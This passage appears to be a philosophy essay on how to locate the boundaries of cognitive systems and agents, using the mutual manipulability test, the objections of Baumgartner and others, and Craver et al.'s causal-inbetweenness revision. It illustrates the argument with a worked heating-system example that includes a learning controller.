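| Otto's notebook | Finding an address | Yes, a wrong entry would send him to the wrong street | Probably, since he would update it | Component, provisionally |

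Kaplan says that mutual manipulability is only a sufficient condition, so something can fail the test and still be a component. But he excludes gravity and the gecko's surface because they fail it. To draw a boundary, he needs a test that excludes things as well as includes them.

The result for the gecko also depends on how we describe the surface. Geckos cling by van der Waals forces, weak attractions that arise when molecules shift the charges in their neighbours. Gripping a wall shifts charges in its outermost molecules, although it doesn't change the wall's surface energy. Preventing that shift would weaken the grip, so the surface passes both parts of the test if we use the shift in charges as the variable. Kaplan's verdict therefore depends on a choice of variable that the test doesn't justify.

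### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) argue that half of the test is impossible to carry out. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding involves certain cells releasing potassium ions, losing pressure and collapsing.

An intervention on the folding with respect to the ions would have to affect the ions only through the folding. But the folding doesn't cause the release of ions, because the release is part of the folding. A touch must therefore affect the two by separate routes, as air pressure affects both a barometer and a storm, so it doesn't count as an intervention on the folding. Nothing else we could do to the leaf counts either, because the leaf can't fold differently unless something changes in its cells. So if mutual manipulability is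 necessary for being a component, no mechanism has any components, and if it is only sufficient, its condition is never met.

Woodward solved a similar problem by exempting routes through the variables that make up a macrovariable, so a touch can count as an intervention on the folding. But the folding and the ions then also cause each other by Woodward's definition, a conclusion that most philosophers who study mechanisms reject. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore also require that it be possible to change a cause before its effect changes. The folding and the cellular changes that make it up happen together, so neither causes the other.

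If every touch causes both the folding and the ion release, this alone could explain why they vary together. So Baumgartner and Gebharter also require that every intervention on the folding change at least one of its proposed parts. If biologists find many ways to make the leaf fold, and all of them affect the cells, the best explanation is that the cellular changes make up the folding. Experiments can give evidence that this requirement is met but never prove it, because it covers every possible intervention.

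### Eye movements and copying

*Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* (Baumgartner and Wilutzky, 2017) applies these objections to an experiment by Ballard and colleagues that Kaplan had used to support extended cognition. Subjects copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen, taking each block from a separate supply. Someone who memorised a block's colour and position together would need only two eye movements per block, from the pattern to the supply and from there to the copy. But subjects usually looked back at the pattern after visiting the supply, presumably because they noted the colour first and the position later. When they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, they took about three times as long.

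Kaplan concludes that the eye movements are components of the cognitive process. Baumgartner and Wilutzky reply that the effect of telling subjects to keep their eyes still can be described in two ways. A supporter of extended cognition can say that the instruction changed the cognitive process and one of its parts at the same time. A critic can say that it changed only the eye movements, which then affected a process in the brain. We can't tell which description is right unless we already know whether the eye movements are part of the cognitive process.

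Baumgartner and Wilutzky also argue that experiments can show that something is not part of a cognitive process, by changing each without changing the other, but can never show that something is part of one. For every model in which physical processes make up a cognitive process, there is another that also fits all the data, in which the physical and cognitive processes vary together only because they have common causes. We have to choose between the models on other grounds, and these conflict. The first model explains why nobody can separate the physical processes from the cognitive one, but the second is simpler because it has fewer kinds of dependence.

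This argument assumes that the cognitive process is not identical to the physical processes that make it up. If copying a block is simply an organised activity of the brain, perhaps together with the eyes, then an instruction doesn't need separate routes to the copying and to that activity. The objection about the two descriptions doesn't need this assumption, because both sides can accept that copying is a physical process and that eye movements affect it, and still disagree about where its boundary lies.

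### From wholes to processes

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, accept that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts, but deny that the experiments require it. A roundworm backs away when someone taps it on the head. Craver and colleagues describe this as a process that begins with the tap and ends with the backward movement. To test whether a certain sensory neuron is a component, researchers can do three things:

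- silence the neuron, tap the worm, and see whether it still backs away normally;
- stimulate the neuron without a tap, and see whether the worm backs away;
- tap the worm, and see whether the neuron fires as the worm backs away.

The experiments intervene only on stages of the process (the tap, the neuron's firing, or both) and then measure later stages, so none of them requires intervening on the process as a whole. If all three succeed, they show that the neuron is causally between the tap and the movement. Craver and colleagues hold that being a component consists in being causally in between in this way, an idea they develop from Harinen's *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014).

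They also require the neuron's activity to match across the experiments. For example, brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron. But the neuron's firing is not a step between brushing and the neuron's death, because brushing never makes it fire as fast as extreme stimulation does.

Passing the revised test is again sufficient, but not necessary, for being part of a mechanism. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Craver and colleagues count it as part of the mechanism because the bicycle won't go without it, but nobody can drive the bicycle forward by changing the bracket. A kidney can also fail the test, because if a surgeon removes one, the other usually takes over and the concentration of the blood stays the same.

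The experiments do little to settle which parts belong to a mechanism. Kaplan discusses the heart's role in recognising objects by sight. Stopping the heart prevents recognition, but stimulating it makes no difference, so he classifies it as a background condition, outside the mechanism. Experiments on the bracket give the same pattern of results, yet the bracket counts as part of its mechanism.

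In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object that the revised test no longer distinguishes parts from causes. A tap changes the input to the worm's response, but changing the response itself would require something like rewiring the worm's brain. They also point out that the test never identifies anything as a non-component, so it can't draw a boundary. However, Gillett et al. (2022), who discuss the danger that cognition will expand to include everything that affects it, recommend the test for finding the boundaries of cognition.

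To find an agent's boundary, we would also need to know where the process starts and ends. Suppose a researcher taps the worm whenever a timer rings. If the process starts with the timer, her finger passes all three experiments. Holding the finger still prevents the worm's response, moving it without the timer produces the response, and the finger moves whenever the timer rings and the worm backs away. Her finger is therefore a component of that process but not part of the worm. Craver and colleagues would accept this, because they hold that a mechanism exists only relative to what it does and that its boundaries often differ from those of bodies and cells.

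### A chain with several possible boundaries

The general criteria for good variables don't require us to choose a process first, so they might do better. We can test them on an invented heating system with four stages:

room temperature → sensor → controller → heater

The room is cold or warm, the sensor reads "cold" or "warm", the controller signals "heat" or "don't heat", and the heater is on or off. For now, we ignore the heater's later effect on the room. The conclusions we draw from this example are arguments, not published results, except where we name a source.

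We could place a boundary at any of the three links. If each stage copies the last perfectly, and we make the room cold half the time, 1 bit of information crosses every boundary. Specificity therefore gives us no reason to prefer one boundary. Proportionality doesn't either, because the temperature, the sensor reading and the controller's signal each account for everything the heater does. For each of these variables, the causal partition has two classes, one that turns the heater on and one that doesn't.

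Now suppose each link makes an error 10 per cent of the time. One link then carries 0.53 bits. Two links in a row give the wrong result when exactly one of them errs. This happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time, so together they carry 0.32 bits. The table gives the information, in bits, between each stage we might set and each later stage.

| Stage we set | Sensor | Controller | Heater |
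|---|---|---|---|
| Room temperature | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Sensor | – | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Controller | – | – | 0.53 |

Specificity now depends on how far apart two stages are, but every boundary still carries the same 0.53 bits, because everything on one side affects the other only through the link between them. The causal partition still has two classes at every stage, because setting a stage to "cold" always makes the heater more likely to come on.

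Unequal error rates would break the tie. If the sensor is wrong 20 per cent of the time, its link with the room carries only 0.28 bits, and Simon and Haugeland's criterion would put the boundary at that link. If the owner then installs a better sensor, but the wire to the heater frays and transmits the wrong signal 20 per cent of the time, the boundary moves to the wire. It would be strange if a frayed wire could put the heater outside the agent, which supports Kaplan's complaint that the strength of an interaction is a poor guide to boundaries.

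However, Kaplan's test has a problem once we include the heater's effect on the room. Changing the air temperature changes whether the system heats, and heating changes the air temperature. Like the tuna's vortices, the air is then a component of the system by Kaplan's reasoning. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, argues that mutual manipulability alone can't settle whether cognition is extended, and the air is a simple example of the difficulty. Others would find this result easier to accept, since *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* holds that continuous two-way causation can make a causal factor a genuine part of a system in the right circumstances.

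### Looking for the least stable link

We could instead compare how well the links hold when circumstances change. Suppose we study the same equipment in an ordinary house, a house where sunlight falls on the sensor, and a house with faulty wiring.

| House | Errors between room and sensor | Errors between sensor and controller | Errors between controller and heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 10% | 10% |
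| Sunny | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Faulty wiring | 10% | 10% | 30% |

If we put boundaries where the links are least stable, the three houses together make the sensor and controller one unit, with the room on one side and the heater on the other. That is sensible, since many real thermostats contain both in a single box. But if we had studied only the first two houses, the heater would have been inside the unit too. If we had studied only the first and third, the only boundary would have been between the controller and the heater. And if the links worked equally well in every house, stability wouldn't favour any boundary.

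This method also assumes that an agent's parts depend on one another more stably than the agent depends on its surroundings, which is often false. For example, the connections in a bird's brain change as it learns, while the pull of gravity on its body hardly varies.

### Treating the agent as one unit

Causal abstraction suggests another approach. If some of the variables form an agent, we might expect to be able to replace them with a single variable and still predict the effects of interventions correctly.

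In the heating system, we can merge many different groups of variables into single units. We can replace the sensor and controller with a unit whose value is the controller's signal, as long as any intervention on the unit sets both stages. The unit then depends on the room, and the heater depends on the unit. We can also merge the controller and heater, or the room and sensor. Each of these coarse models is exact, so we can't identify the agent just by finding a group that gives a good abstraction.

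A group that skips a variable in the middle of the chain does worse. Suppose we combine the sensor and heater into one unit and leave the controller outside. If the unit's value is only whether the heater is on, setting that value is an ambiguous intervention, because the controller's signal depends on what we did to the sensor. If the unit's value records both the sensor and the heater, the unit and the controller affect each other, so the coarse model has a causal loop that is absent from the original chain. We can reject this group if we don't allow abstraction to create new loops.

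How we summarise a group also matters. Suppose we summarise the sensor and controller by counting how many of them indicate that the room is cold. This count is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. A count of one has no single effect on the heater, because either the sensor or the controller could be the one indicating cold.

The result also depends on which interventions are allowed. Suppose an engineer can open the box and warm the sensor by hand. If each link errs 10 per cent of the time, the controller will respond correctly in only 90 per cent of cases, whatever the temperature of the room. No intervention in the coarse model has this effect. A householder who can't open the box may treat the sensor and controller as one unit, but the engineer needs to distinguish them.

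### Adding a controller that learns

An ordinary thermostat doesn't adapt when someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. Suppose we replace the controller with one that learns, and it reverses its signals after a week of making the room colder. *Discovering Agents* looks for behaviour that changes like this when its consequences change. Under that approach, the controller's signal is a decision, and the room's later temperature is what the decision promotes. The sensor and heater have not changed how they respond to their inputs.

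This helps more than specificity or abstraction in deciding between the boundaries, since it distinguishes the controller from the other stages. But it doesn't settle whether the sensor and heater are part of the agent, as eyes and muscles are part of an animal, or equipment the agent uses. The result also depends on which variables we list, as it did with the thermometer and its blueprint. If we leave out the controller and describe the heater as responding directly to the sensor, the method will identify the heater's state as the decision.

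The result also depends on how long the researcher observes the system. If the controller follows a fixed rule, nothing adapts within a week, so she would find no agent in that time. But if the owner replaces faulty equipment within a month, a researcher who waits that long will see the heating adapt. She could then say that the agent is the owner, or the owner and the heating system together.

### Is there an agent apart from a frame?

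We can call the choices behind such a verdict a frame. They include which variables we list, which interventions we allow, which environments we compare and how long we wait. In the heating example, whether there is an agent and where it ends both depend on the frame.

People still can't draw boundaries however they like. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but once we choose a frame, measurements settle the speed. Similarly, someone who understands the heating system can work out what one researcher would find after a day and another after a month. The two results don't conflict, and either researcher could be wrong about her own result.

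Unlike speeds, which physicists can convert from one frame to another with a simple rule, boundaries have no simple rule for converting them from one list of variables to another. If a description of the heating system leaves out the controller, we can't tell from the description that the decision takes place between the sensor and the heater without knowing more about the system.

A frame can also be better or worse for a particular purpose. A repairer finding out why a house is cold needs to distinguish the controller from the heater, while a power company predicting demand may treat them as one. Baumgartner and Wilutzky similarly hold that deciding what belongs to cognition is partly a pragmatic matter.

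### Rejecting bad boundaries

The best argument for the criteria is that they can rule out many boundaries, even if they can't select one. Suppose the controller has an indicator light that comes on whenever it signals "heat". If the light works perfectly, it carries a full bit of information about the signal. But covering the light, breaking it or switching it on by hand never affects the heater. So the light is not part of the process that turns the heater on, however closely the two are correlated.

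We have to intervene under a variety of conditions to exclude something in this way. Removing one kidney, for example, may make no difference while the other works, but it makes a large difference when the other has failed. Baumgartner and Gebharter treat it as uncontroversial that a part is not a component if it makes no difference under any circumstances. This criterion excludes the light but not a kidney.

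In the original chain, there are 14 ways to choose an agent that includes some but not all of the four stages. Suppose again that the controller learns. We can then narrow down the possibilities step by step:

| Requirement | Possible agents left |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| The group has no gaps along the chain | 9 |
| It includes the stage that adapts | 5 |
| It does not include the temperature that the controller regulates | 4 |

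The no-gaps requirement applies only to a single pass along the chain. When an agent senses the results of its own actions, causal influence leaves it and returns, and we wouldn't want to reject it for that. The last requirement isn't a general rule either, because mammals regulate their own body temperature.

The four remaining possibilities are the controller alone, the controller with the sensor, the controller with the heater, and all three. The controller belongs to all four, but this doesn't show that it is the real agent, because the same reasoning would make the agent smaller whenever we described the system in more detail. If the controller contains a memory that stores the rule and a circuit that applies it, only the memory changes when the controller learns, so by the same reasoning the memory alone would be the agent.
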